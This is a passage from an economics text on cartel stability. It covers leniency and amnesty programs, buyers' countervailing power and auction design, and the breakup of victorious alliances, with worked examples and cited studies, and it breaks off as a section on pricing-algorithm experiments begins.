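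The four price-setting sellers illustrate the effect. Each earns 25 per period from the cartel, or nearly 100 once by undercutting the others. Suppose interest is 5 per cent per period and an authority has a 15 per cent chance per period of discovering the cartel, ending it for good and fining each member 45. A loyal member then expects to pay 6.75 in fines in each period that the cartel operates, and membership is worth about 96 today.

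| | No leniency | Amnesty for the first to confess | Amnesty plus the other members' fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying loyal | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Value of undercutting, and confessing if it pays | 93 | 100 | 235 |
| Fine per member needed to break the cartel | 49 | 40 | 8 |

Without leniency, a member that cheats still risks a fine, so it does slightly better by staying loyal. With amnesty, it can undercut the others, confess immediately and keep the whole 100. If the authority also pays it the other three members' fines as a reward, even a small fine is enough to break the cartel. In 2004 Giancarlo Spagnolo argued for programs of this kind, which give the first informant at least full immunity and later ones nothing.

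Amnesty also makes a cartel more vulnerable to suspicion among its members. If the fine were 35, loyalty would be worth about 104, so amnesty alone would not break the cartel. But a member may worry that another is about to undercut and confess. If it stays loyal, it would then sell nothing and pay the full fine. If it undercuts and confesses at the same time as the other, it shares the sales and has an even chance of getting the amnesty. A member would therefore stay loyal only if it thought the chance of betrayal was below about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent without a leniency program.

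Once a cartel has broken up, its former members have no future profits to protect. If all four keep quiet, each faces an expected fine of 5.25. Any one of them can avoid the fine by confessing first, but if all four confess, three pay in full and the average fine is about 26.

### How leniency can help a cartel

Massimo Motta and Michele Polo published the first formal analysis of leniency programs in 2003. They stressed the value of giving leniency to firms that confess after an investigation has started, but showed that reduced fines also make collusion cheaper.

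For example, suppose the four sellers face a 30 per cent chance of investigation each period, and if nobody confesses, the authority convicts them half the time. With a fine of 45 each, a seller expects to pay 6.75 per period. If every member that confesses during an investigation gets 80 per cent off, they all confess and pay 9 each. The expected fine falls to 2.7 even though the authority convicts them twice as often, so the program helps them if they can soon start colluding again. If only the first to confess escapes the fine and the others pay in full, the average expected fine rises to about 10.

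Spagnolo calls a leniency program exploitable if firms can profit by repeatedly forming cartels and reporting them. The risk comes mainly from generous treatment of members that were not the first to report.

Leniency can also give members a way to punish cheats. A member that loses its customers to a cheat may want to report the cartel in revenge, and amnesty spares it the fine it would otherwise have to pay for doing so. In the example with a fine of 45, a cheat that earns 100 and is then reported keeps only 55, less than the 96 it would get by staying loyal. So amnesty weakens the cartel if a cheat can confess before its victims find out, but may strengthen it if the victims can report first.

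### Leniency in the laboratory

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, put participants in fixed groups of three sellers. Each unit cost 100, and each seller chose a price from 101 to 110. The lowest price won all the sales. If all three agreed to talk, they had a minute to narrow down a common price by exchanging acceptable ranges. These talks counted as a cartel.

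In two of the four treatments, a cartel had a 15 per cent chance of discovery each period, and discovery meant a fine for each member of 10 per cent of its revenue for that period. Under leniency, the first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full.

| Treatment | Periods in which a group formed a cartel | Periods with a price above 101 | Cartels in which a member undercut the agreed price |
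|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | – | 47% | – |
| Talk allowed | 47% | 60% | 72% |
| Talk and fines | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Talk, fines and leniency | 13% | 16% | 97% |

No cartel in the leniency treatment lasted more than one period, and members reported 78 per cent of the cartels. Leniency did not make participants in general less willing to talk, but about a tenth of those in the leniency treatment refused every time, and one refusal was enough to prevent a cartel. Those who formed cartels agreed on prices about as high as in the other treatments, then broke the agreements more often. Only about half of the successful cheats protected themselves by confessing, although theory predicts that all of them would.

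*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reported a less encouraging result. Participants played in pairs and sold similar but not identical products. Each earned 100 if both competed and 180 if both charged the best joint price. A participant who cheated could earn 296 and leave their partner with 20. Participants could report the cartel either before or after prices became public, so one who cheated could confess before their partner found out.

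Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but average prices rose above those in a treatment with no antitrust law. Members of the surviving cartels reported cheats even though they were fined too, and the threat of being reported seems to have kept prices high. Leniency for the first to report prevented more cartels and lowered average prices, though not below their level with no antitrust law. Participants no longer used reports as revenge. The cartels that did form were more stable, perhaps because members expected especially low prices after a breach and a confession. After such a breach, pairs almost never formed a cartel again.

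When informants also received a reward paid from their partners' fines, prices fell to the competitive level. Some participants still formed cartels, but mainly to report their partners and collect the reward.

The two experiments differ in group size, products, fines and the timing of confessions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Both also restricted what members could discuss. In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (2020), Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek let participants write freely to each other and found that leniency had little effect. Cooper and Kühn's results suggest that this is because people who communicate freely can make specific threats and express anger at a breach. Every cartel in Hinloopen and Soetevent's leniency treatment collapsed, perhaps as much because agreements reached by exchanging numbers are weak as because amnesty is powerful.

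The law may also weaken a cartel without anyone confessing, by making its members less willing to speak openly. In the experiment *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, participants were less likely to discuss price-fixing openly when they faced sanctions, and average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit.

### The field record

Convictions rose sharply after the reforms. *Fighting Hard Core Cartels* (Hüschelrath and Weigand, 2010) reports that the European Commission decided 10 cartel cases in 1995–1999 and 33 in 2005–2009, while its fines grew from €292 million to almost €9.8 billion. These figures cannot show whether leniency reduced collusion, because convictions would also rise if there were more cartels to catch.

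In 2009 Nathan Miller inferred leniency's effect on cartels from the timing of American cases. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when the program starts. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels left to find. Miller found this pattern after the 1993 reform. Steffen Brenner, also publishing in 2009, found no significant increase in deterrence from the European program of 1996. The early European rules left firms less certain of immunity, which may explain the difference. Neither study measured prices, and Bigoni and colleagues caution that prices may not fall when there are fewer cartels if the remaining ones are stronger.

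Applications then fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021 in the countries that report figures to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One common explanation is private lawsuits. Amnesty protects a firm from fines, but its customers can still sue for what they overpaid, and a confession gives them much of the evidence they need.

The four-seller example shows how strongly private damages could deter a first confession. A member that has just undercut the others faces a 15 per cent chance of discovery if it keeps quiet. If it confesses, it avoids the fine of 45 but must expect to pay damages. Confessing is worthwhile only if those damages are less than about 8, under a third of what a loyal member earns in a single period. A firm that has colluded for years would owe far more. Damages deter a member much less once it is sure that another will confess, because it will have to pay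 them anyway and confessing first saves it the fine.

Legislators have tried to reduce the conflict. American plaintiffs can normally claim three times their loss, but since 2004 a leniency applicant that helps them has had to pay only the actual damages from its own sales. A 2014 EU directive limits a successful applicant's liability mainly to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers.

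Abolishing damages for informants would leave their customers uncompensated, and damages can hold down cartel prices in a way that fixed fines do not. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) models a cartel that raises its price gradually because sudden rises attract suspicion. If the only penalty is a fixed fine, the price eventually reaches the level it would have reached without antitrust law, but it stops at a lower level if damages grow with the overcharge.

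Applications could also have fallen because there are fewer cartels to report. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2021 that believing cartels were disappearing would take "a very hopeful view of human nature" (quoted in Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*). Cartels may also be leaving less evidence. Competition Policy International (2019) asked whether leniency would stay effective if firms left no "paper trail" of their communications. The number of applications alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

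Leniency still produces large cases. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million for colluding over the recycling of old vehicles. Mercedes-Benz, which had revealed the cartel, paid no fine. That June the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, but it had opened that case on its own initiative.

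In July 2025 the US Department of Justice began offering individuals who report antitrust crimes 15 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, if these come to at least $1 million. It announced the first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. The experiment rewarded member firms, whereas these awards go to individuals such as employees, as the lysine informant was. An employee has no share of the cartel's future profits to lose, so a firm's own staff may be more likely to report the cartel than the other member firms are.

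Talking strengthens a group when its members can agree on a specific response to a breach and care whether the others reproach them. Offering amnesty threatens the group when a member trusts the authority to keep its word, can confess before the others react, and would not face a larger penalty than the one it escapes.

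## Buyers' defences: large orders, outside supply and auction design

Fines and amnesty require a competition authority, but a cartel's customers can also make collusion harder by the way they buy. In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined "countervailing power" for the ability of large buyers to win lower prices from powerful suppliers. His examples included a national grocery chain getting discounts from food producers, and car makers getting them from steel producers. Stigler criticised the idea two years later. Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008) describes it as still controversial, partly because economists have no single accepted model of bargaining between a few large sellers and a few large buyers.

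### Why a large order tempts a cartel member

In 1955 and 1956, the five American producers of the antibiotic tetracycline all came to quote the Veterans Administration (VA) $19.1884 for a bottle of 100 capsules. The VA's largest order was for 30,000 bottles, but in October 1956 the armed services' purchasing agency asked for 94,000. Two producers bid the usual price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.

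*A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) uses this case to introduce a theory of why large orders break cartels. A temporary boom makes cheating more tempting, and a buyer can create its own boom by holding back orders and placing them all at once.

Suppose a buyer needs one delivery per period, worth 100 more to it than it costs the sellers to supply. A delivery loses 10 per cent of its value for each period the buyer waits. Four sellers set prices and have a discount factor of 0.86. They charge the full value, so they share 100 per period and the buyer gains nothing.

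Now the buyer waits and asks for three deliveries together, worth 100, 90 and 81, or 271 in total. A seller that undercuts the others gains about 203, because it gets nearly all of this instead of a quarter. Its share of future collusion is worth only about 154, so it cheats. The sellers can prevent this only by charging no more than about 205 for the three deliveries, which leaves the buyer with 66.

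The sellers can foresee this, so they have to charge less in ordinary periods to make waiting unattractive. Under Snyder's formula, they can charge at most about 54 above cost. The buyer then orders every period and never has to carry out its threat.

To extract the full value, n sellers need a discount factor of at least

δ ≥ (n − 1) / (n − θ)

where θ is the fraction of its value that a delivery keeps after a delay of one period. If a delayed delivery is worthless, θ is zero and four sellers need the usual 0.75. If θ is 0.9, they need about 0.97. For any given θ, sufficiently patient sellers can still collude fully. But however patient they are, a buyer that loses little enough by waiting can hold two sellers to about 80 per cent of the full profit. The same equation gives about 45 per cent for four sellers.

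### One annual contract instead of twelve monthly ones

A buyer can also combine future orders. Suppose the four sellers compete for a contract every month, so their agreement holds only if their monthly discount factor, δ, is at least 0.75. If the buyer switches to annual contracts, a seller that undercuts the others earns 100 a month for a year. The others know at once that they have lost, but they cannot win the business back until the contract ends. By the lag formula, δ¹² must now be at least 0.75, so δ must be at least about 0.976.

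Over a year, that is a discount factor of 0.75. A firm that pays 10 per cent interest meets this threshold unless it thinks the cartel has at least an 18 per cent chance of ending each year. The 81 convicted cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample ended at a rate of about 12 per cent a year. Four sellers facing that risk could keep a cartel together under annual contracts, but not under two-year ones.

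The calculation also assumes that the sellers have no other customers. If they have others, they can punish the winner of an annual contract by starting a price war elsewhere the following month. The table shows the size of this effect in Snyder's model with several buyers, again assuming four sellers and a 10 per cent loss of value per period of delay.

| Largest buyer's share of the market | Discount factor needed for full collusion |
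|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.88 |
| 10% or less | 0.75 |

In this example, a buyer with a tenth of the market gains nothing by threatening to wait.

In Snyder's model, when small buyers merge their purchasing, the price falls for every buyer, including those outside the merger. This is because the sellers earn less from the merged buyer than they did from its members separately, so they have less to lose from a price war. A buyer that grows by adding new business also gets a lower price, but the sellers earn more from it in total, so they have more reason to protect the cartel and can charge the other buyers more.

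### Making the product or finding another supplier

A buyer that can make the product itself for less than the cartel charges can avoid the cartel's price even if no member cheats. Suppose a plant costs 40 per period to maintain, plus 4 per unit made. A buyer that needs 10 units per period can make them for 8 each, so the cartel cannot charge it 14. A buyer that needs only 2 would spend 24 on each, so it has to pay the cartel's price of 14. Snyder cites models in which large buyers get discounts for this reason.

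Buyers' threat to supply themselves limits the cartel's price but does not necessarily make cheating more tempting. When the price falls from 14 to 8, the gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war shrink by the same proportion, so the four sellers still need a discount factor of at least 0.75.

A buyer can also help a newcomer enter. In the earlier example, an entry cost of 100 deterred a newcomer that needed five periods to build its plant. Suppose a buyer promises to take the newcomer's 2 units at a price of 13 for ten periods, whatever happens to the cartel. At 5 per cent interest, those sales are worth about 114 to the newcomer, so it enters. But the buyer may find itself paying 13 when everyone else pays 4, while the cartel's other customers benefit from the entry without taking that risk.

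### Does size matter, or the ability to switch?

Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, tried to separate the effect of a buyer's size from that of its ability to switch drugs, using American wholesale prices for 132 antibiotics between 1992 and 1996. Chain drugstores buy far more than independent ones, but both generally have to supply the drug that the doctor prescribed. Hospitals can require their doctors to prescribe from a list of approved drugs, so a manufacturer that charges a hospital too much may lose its place on the list.

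| Type of antibiotic | Chain drugstores' discount compared with independents | Hospitals' discount compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Brand with no generic competitor | none | 8% |
| Brand with generic competitors | 0.3% | 33% |
| Generic with one manufacturer | 1.7% | 15% |
| Generic with several manufacturers | no clear discount | 15% |

These figures are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large discounts. The 33 per cent is about 28 per cent in ordinary terms.

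Drugstores received almost no discount for size alone. Chains may have received no discount on generics with several manufacturers because competition had already pushed those prices close to cost. Hospitals received their largest discount on branded drugs with generic competitors, where their freedom to switch gave them the greatest advantage over drugstores.

Ellison and Snyder could not compare the sizes of hospitals and drugstores directly, but the largest hospital chain had only about 170 hospitals while the largest drugstore chain had thousands of stores. Their data also omit secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely to receive, so hospitals' true discounts may have been larger. A 2008 British inquiry into groceries similarly found that large retailers paid less for store-brand goods, which many suppliers could make, but not for the suppliers' own brands.

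The study suggests that a purchasing alliance will save little unless its members are willing to drop a supplier. It does not measure whether the drug manufacturers were colluding, so it does not show that a large order breaks a cartel.

### Sealed bids and open auctions

In an open auction, bidders can see and answer one another's offers. The price rises when someone is selling, which economists call an ascending auction, and falls when someone is buying. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder makes a single secret offer. The format matters a great deal to a bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete.

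Suppose a buyer auctions an order for 10 units and will pay at most 14 for each. The four sellers agree that one of them should win at 14. In an open auction, a member that breaks the agreement by offering 13.99 gains nothing, because the chosen winner can keep undercutting it until the price reaches their common cost of 4. The ring therefore needs neither patience nor the threat of a later price war. With sealed bids, the chosen winner cannot respond, so a member that offers 13.99 earns nearly 100, and only the fear of losing future profits can deter it. The threshold is again 0.75.

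Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues make this argument in *Bidding rings and the design of anti-collusive measures for auctions and procurements* and recommend sealed bids wherever collusion is a concern. In *Bidder collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2007) compared first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, with second-price auctions, in which it pays the second-best bid. They showed that a ring that cannot control its members' bids can still eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. This holds even when some bidders are outside the ring.

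Open auctions also let bidders negotiate through their bids. In a German auction of radio spectrum in 1999, the telephone company Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five of the ten blocks and 20 million on the other five. Any new bid had to be 10 per cent higher, and 18.18 plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20. A manager at Mannesmann's rival T-Mobil said there was no agreement, but that T-Mobil had interpreted the bid as an offer (Klemperer 2002). T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper blocks and left the others to Mannesmann. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the blocks at the same low price.

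Kwasnica and Sherstyuk found that laboratory bidders who met repeatedly in ascending auctions for several objects also often colluded without communicating directly, by signalling, dividing up the objects or taking turns. An organiser that prefers an open auction can still reduce the risk through its rules for registering bidders and revealing information during the auction. Marshall and Marx show in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that these rules can block some kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier.

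The US Forest Service has sold timber through both open and sealed-bid auctions. Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano (2011), in *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions*, found that sealed bidding attracted more small bidders, who won more of the timber, and that it sometimes raised more revenue. However, a model without collusion can also explain these effects, because small firms in it have a better chance of winning with sealed bids and so are more likely to take part. The timber sales are therefore good evidence that sealed bids attract outsiders, but weaker evidence that they break up bidding rings.

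### What losing bidders learn

When a ring member loses a sealed auction it expected to win, it knows immediately that something went wrong. The buyer cannot conceal the loss, but it can conceal the winner's name and price, so the loser cannot tell which of the other three members cheated. If outsiders also bid, one of them may have won without any member cheating, and the ring then faces the usual problem of imperfect monitoring.

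Governments often publish every bid so that officials cannot secretly favour a friend. Stigler pointed out in 1964 that opening sealed bids in public, with each bidder's name and price, is an ideal way for a cartel to detect price cutting by its members. Officials could instead publish the results later or show them only to an auditor, but delay makes it harder for honest bidders to challenge a corrupt award.

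Irregular orders can disrupt a ring whose members take turns to win. When monthly orders are equal, the member that has just won is the most tempted to cheat, because it has the longest wait until its next turn. Four members can sustain this rotation if their discount factor is at least about 0.82. At 0.86, the most tempted member's future turns are worth about 140, so it has no reason to steal an order worth 100, but it would gain by stealing an unexpected order worth 300. To prevent this, the ring must bid low enough to earn no more than about 140 on the large order.

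Unpredictable order dates alone do not help the buyer. If an annual order is equally likely to come in any month, the four sellers need a monthly discount factor of at least 0.973 to sustain collusion, slightly below the 0.976 they need if it always comes in the same month. The next order might come soon, so a seller that cheats cannot count on a full year without punishment.

### Why buyers often fail to use these defences

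Many cartels sell to thousands of small customers, none of which can place an order large enough to tempt a member to cheat. Those customers could buy together, but Snyder notes that a coalition of buyers tends to be unstable unless its members share the gains. Each buyer would prefer to keep buying while others delay their orders, which is a free-rider problem much like the cartel's.

The defences can also conflict. A large contract tempts cartel members to cheat, but an outsider that can make only 2 units cannot bid for an order of 10, and a long contract gives newcomers fewer chances to compete. Many small tenders may make a cartel harder to hide. Kovacic and colleagues point out that senior managers who run a cartel cannot personally submit hundreds of bids, so they rely on sales staff who usually do not know about it. Those staff may realise what is happening when managers tell them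 to stop pursuing certain customers.

A cartel can also adapt to a buyer that always purchases in the same way. Its members can take turns winning contracts if they know the buyer's schedule, or compensate those that lose a large contract, as the vitamin producers compensated members that had sold too little. Even if a large buyer gets a lower price, its own customers may not benefit. Snyder describes models in which countervailing power raises the prices consumers pay.

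A large order threatens a group when one buyer controls a substantial part of what the members hope to gain and the other members cannot quickly punish the member that wins the order by competing for its other sales. Secret bids threaten the group when members cannot respond to an offer before the buyer accepts it. Outside supply limits what the group can demand only if the buyer can and will use it.

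## Alliances and ruling coalitions: what happens after a victory

A very large order tempts cartel members to cheat because so much of the gain comes at once. An alliance that wins a war or seizes a government faces an extreme version of this problem, since most of its gain comes from a single victory.

Victory also changes two things that most cartel models hold constant. It removes the common enemy, which was one reason for the members to stay together, and the division of the gain can change how strong each member is. A seller that gets a poor share of this year's profit can still start a price war next year, but a country that gets a poor share of conquered territory may be too weak to fight for a better one, and a junta member who loses out may be in prison or dead.

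In Friedman's model, members are deterred from cheating because those they cheat survive to punish them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses two gunslingers to show what happens when the victim may not survive. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Expecting to meet again many times does not deter either from shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

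### No larger than it needs to be

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that people form coalitions just large enough to win. If five equal politicians are dividing 100 by majority vote, three can take 33 each. Adding a fourth would reduce each share to 25 without helping them win. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, Riker derived the rule for situations in which one side's gain is the other's loss, members can pay one another, and everyone is rational and fully informed.

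Riker also applied the principle to the end of a total war. Once the losers are out of the contest, a coalition that was just large enough to win includes everybody who is left. Its members have no one else to take from, so they begin to quarrel among themselves. He concluded from the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars that winning coalitions do not last long after victory.

Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* describes a later study that found the size principle also applies to military alliances. The finding supports Riker's account of how many members join, but not his claim about what they do after winning.

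### Why a trio can be safer than a pair

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of what the winners do to each other next. It describes rulers in a country where no law protects them from one another. The rules are as follows:

- each member has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows
- any group with more than half of the coalition's total power can remove the rest
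- members who are out lose everything and never return
- those who remain divide the gain in proportion to their power
- they can then remove more members, and nobody can make a binding promise not to

Suppose members A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third. A and B, for example, hold 7 of the total 12. But with C gone, B would have more than half of the remaining power and would remove A. A can foresee this, so it refuses to join B against C. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so the trio is stable. Riker's principle would instead favour a coalition of A and B, the weakest pair that can win.

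If a member with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and the original trio holds 12 of it, just over half. The three remove the newcomer, even though it is the strongest member, and are again safe with one another. None of them would do better by siding with the 10, because it could remove any one of them afterwards. Even the 4 and the 5 together have only 9, too little to stop it.

| Power of the members | Who remains | Reason |
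|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 | It has more than half of the power |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | The weaker member of any pair would be the next to go |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | They have 12 of 22, and no other safe group can win |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | They have 9 of 14, and each gets a larger share than in any other safe group |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 | It has more than half of the power |

Adding a weak newcomer can therefore also lead to the strongest member's removal. If members have nearly but not exactly equal power, the same rules allow stable groups of one, three, seven or fifteen, but none of four, five or six. In a group of four, for instance, three members can remove the fourth and then trust each other. Gaining or losing one member can thus make a stable group unstable.

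The model leaves out friendship, ideology and uncertainty about who is stronger. It also keeps each member's power fixed. If the member with power 5 in the original trio grew to 8, it could remove both partners, and they would have reason to worry before that happened.

### A member that will be stronger tomorrow

It is hard to make a lasting bargain with a rising power, and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose two victors, A and B, hold territory that yields 100 per period. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of the income. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, but A is growing quickly, so B's chance will be 30 per cent from the next period on. Both have a discount factor of 0.9.

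If B attacks now, it can expect an average of 56 per period, or 560 in total. If B waits, A will be able to get 56 per period by fighting, so A will not accept less. That leaves at most 44 per period for B. Even if A gave B the whole 100 today, B could expect only 496 in total, so B attacks.

Both would do better if A gave B 66 in every period, since A would keep 34 and can expect only 24 from a war today. But A would have no reason to keep a promise to do this after it had grown. Fearon stresses that neither side in such a case is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions. The declining side attacks because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a future attack.

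Patience has the opposite effect here from its effect in Friedman's cartel. B would accept 100 today and 44 in each later period if its discount factor were below about 0.79. A more patient B attacks because it gives more weight to the later periods, when it would receive only 44.

The speed of the change matters as well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a simple condition for very patient parties. If a war destroys a fraction d of the income and Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, they fight when

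Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the income, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war, and A's rise is 40 points. If A instead gained 4 points per period for ten periods, it could keep the peace by making concessions along the way, because B would never lose enough in one period to justify a war.

Powell shows that two other causes of war work in the same way. One is the advantage of striking first, since a party that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack. The other is a dispute over a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. In both cases, the threshold in this example is again 25 points.

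A rising member can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of what makes it stronger. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. Cartels that raise a growing member's quota do the reverse, since they give more to the member that is gaining strength.

### The Balkan League and the Allies of 1945

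In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed the Balkan League and attacked the Ottoman Empire. They won quickly and signed a peace treaty on 30 May 1913. A month later, Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece.

Bulgaria and Serbia had agreed before the war how to divide Macedonia. But the great powers then created an independent Albania, which kept Serbia from taking a port on the Adriatic. Serbia wanted more of Macedonia in return, and its army already occupied much of the land that the agreement gave Bulgaria. Bulgaria and Greece had not agreed on any division, and Greek troops had reached the port of Salonika just before the Bulgarians. Serbia and Greece made an alliance against Bulgaria two days after the peace treaty.

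This looks like a commitment problem. Serbia had promised land when it needed Bulgaria's help, and had little reason to hand it over after the victory. Bulgaria's bargaining position was also weakening, because its rivals were digging in and its commanders could not keep a tired peasant army in the field for long. The two weaker partners combined against the strongest, as they might in the ruling-coalition model.

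However, Bulgaria badly misjudged its chances. Romania and the Ottomans joined the war against it, and it lost most of what it had gained. Fearon's and Powell's examples do not require such a mistake, so the case is not clean evidence for their mechanism.

The Allied coalition of the Second World War broke up more slowly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union disagreed about the future of Poland and Germany, and in 1949 the Americans and British helped found NATO, a military alliance against the Soviet Union. West Germany, part of the enemy they had defeated, joined NATO in 1955. The coalition had split, but Britain and the United States remained allies.

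The Soviet Union was also a member that would soon be much stronger. Only the United States had atomic bombs until August 1949, and some Americans argued for attacking before this advantage disappeared, but their government did not attack. One possible reason is that war would have been too destructive. Under Powell's condition, no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that would destroy half of what the parties are fighting over. But the condition cannot show that the expected destruction deterred American leaders, because they also had political and moral reasons not to attack.

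### How common post-victory breakup is

Phillips and Wolford (2021) report in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that won wars between 1815 and the time of their study, at least two members later fought each other. This is a high rate, but larger coalitions have more pairs of members that could fight, and a later war may have had little to do with the original victory. They also found that shifts in power within a coalition can undermine its settlement. A defeated side that remains strong and threatening can hold the victors together.

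The political scientist James Davis disputes the usual explanation for these breakups, which is that victors fall out over the spoils or come to see each other as the main threat. *Victims of Success?*, a report he wrote on a NATO research fellowship, examines coalitions of great powers from 1814 to 1945 and finds that only the 1945 coalition fits this theory, and only partly.

The disagreement is partly about causes. Prussia and Austria defeated Denmark in 1864, divided two duchies between them in 1865 and went to war with each other in 1866. Davis argues that the dispute over the duchies was a proxy for a deeper one over who would lead a united Germany. If so, the alliance only postponed an existing quarrel. It still broke up within two years of victory, so the case supports the general pattern of breakup more than it undermines his explanation.

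After the First World War, Britain and France argued about how much Germany should pay, but they did not turn against each other. Both still regarded Germany as the main danger to Europe. This agrees with Phillips and Wolford's finding about strong defeated enemies.

### Alliances that outlived their enemy

The coalition that defeated Napoleon nearly broke up while its members were still negotiating the peace. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against their allies, Russia and Prussia, over the future of Poland and Saxony. The parties compromised. After Napoleon returned from exile in March, the four victors fought him again, and they renewed their alliance that November.

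The victors admitted France to their alliance in 1818, and the resulting Concert of Europe, a system of regular consultation among the great powers, lasted in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. They had left France largely intact, which Davis attributes partly to their fear that a harsh peace would cause further unrest. The Russian tsar also thought that a strong France would keep Prussia and Austria from pursuing independent policies in central Europe. The victors thus preserved an outside danger that gave them a reason to cooperate.

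NATO is a harder case for theories of breakup, because it grew from 16 members in 1991, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist, to 32 in 2024. Davis reports that Kenneth Waltz, a leading balance-of-power theorist, called the alliance "a disappearing thing". Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane attributed its survival to the range of tasks it had taken on, including managing the risk of conflict among its members. Such an organisation is harder to build than to maintain, so members may find new uses for it when the original threat is gone.

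Stephen Walt, who had earlier written that victorious coalitions are likely to disintegrate, gave a broader account of survival in a 1997 article. He argued that alliances weaken when members stop seeing the same threat, doubt each other's promises or change politically at home. They are more likely to endure if:

- a powerful member bears a large part of the cost and can discourage others from leaving
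- members fear that abandoning one ally would make their other promises less believable
- influential groups at home benefit from the alliance
- the alliance has permanent staff and capabilities that suit new tasks
- members share political values or think of themselves as one community

NATO had most of these advantages, so its history cannot show which mattered most. Russia also remained a large military power, and many of the countries that joined later feared it. NATO's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that an alliance can last without an enemy.

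### How often allies keep their promises

Researchers have also counted how often states do what their alliance treaties require when a war begins. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky put the figure at 27 per cent. Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues later checked what each treaty promised, since many did not oblige a state to join the war in question, and found that states had honoured about three-quarters of their commitments. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, reports the same rate.

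Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, found that states honoured 50 per cent of their commitments, 25 percentage points lower than Leeds and her colleagues had found. The main reason for the difference is the period covered. Leeds and her colleagues' data stopped in 1944, while the new data ran from 1816 to 2003. States honoured 66 per cent of commitments before 1945 but only 22 per cent afterwards. The later years therefore account for about 16 of the 25 points, and revisions to the earlier data for the other 9.

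Some decisions are also hard to classify. Greece and Serbia were still allies when Bulgaria attacked Serbia in 1915, but Greece stayed out. The Greek government argued that its treaty with Serbia did not cover a war involving the great powers.

These rates cover only alliances that had to fight, so they don't measure how likely a typical ally is to keep its word. An alliance that potential attackers believe in may never have to fight. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, likewise notes that defensive alliances are meant to deter attacks as well as to help win wars. Nieman and Gibler similarly argue that alliances in peaceful regions are seldom broken because nobody calls on members to honor them. The low rate after 1945 may partly reflect which alliances were tested.

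Whether states keep a promise also depends heavily on the kind of promise. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states honoured 74 per cent of commitments to join an attack but only 37 per cent of promises not to attack each other, which are closer to what victors need from one another. States may sign non-aggression pacts mainly with countries they already distrust, so the 37 per cent figure probably exaggerates the danger between close allies.

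Victory threatens a group when its opponent is no longer dangerous and the members have no other lasting reason to cooperate. Dividing the gains threatens it when some members can permanently weaken or remove others without expecting to be next. A member's growth threatens it when that growth is sudden and large compared with what the members would lose in a fight, and when no court, feature of an AI agent's software, or other mechanism can hold the growing member to its promises.

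## Controlled experiments with pricing algorithms and language models

Researchers who study software agents can run the same market hundreds of times and change one feature at a time. They can also copy a market halfway through a run to see what would happen if one seller cheated. Historians cannot test in this way whether a more patient Bulgaria would have changed the course of the Balkan wars.

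### A simulated market and its profit index

Most of these experiments use a market that Emilio Calvano and three co-authors adopted for the study of pricing algorithms in 2020. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to make. They set prices at the same time in every period, and some customers buy nothing if both prices are high. Seller 1's share of the customers is

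q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

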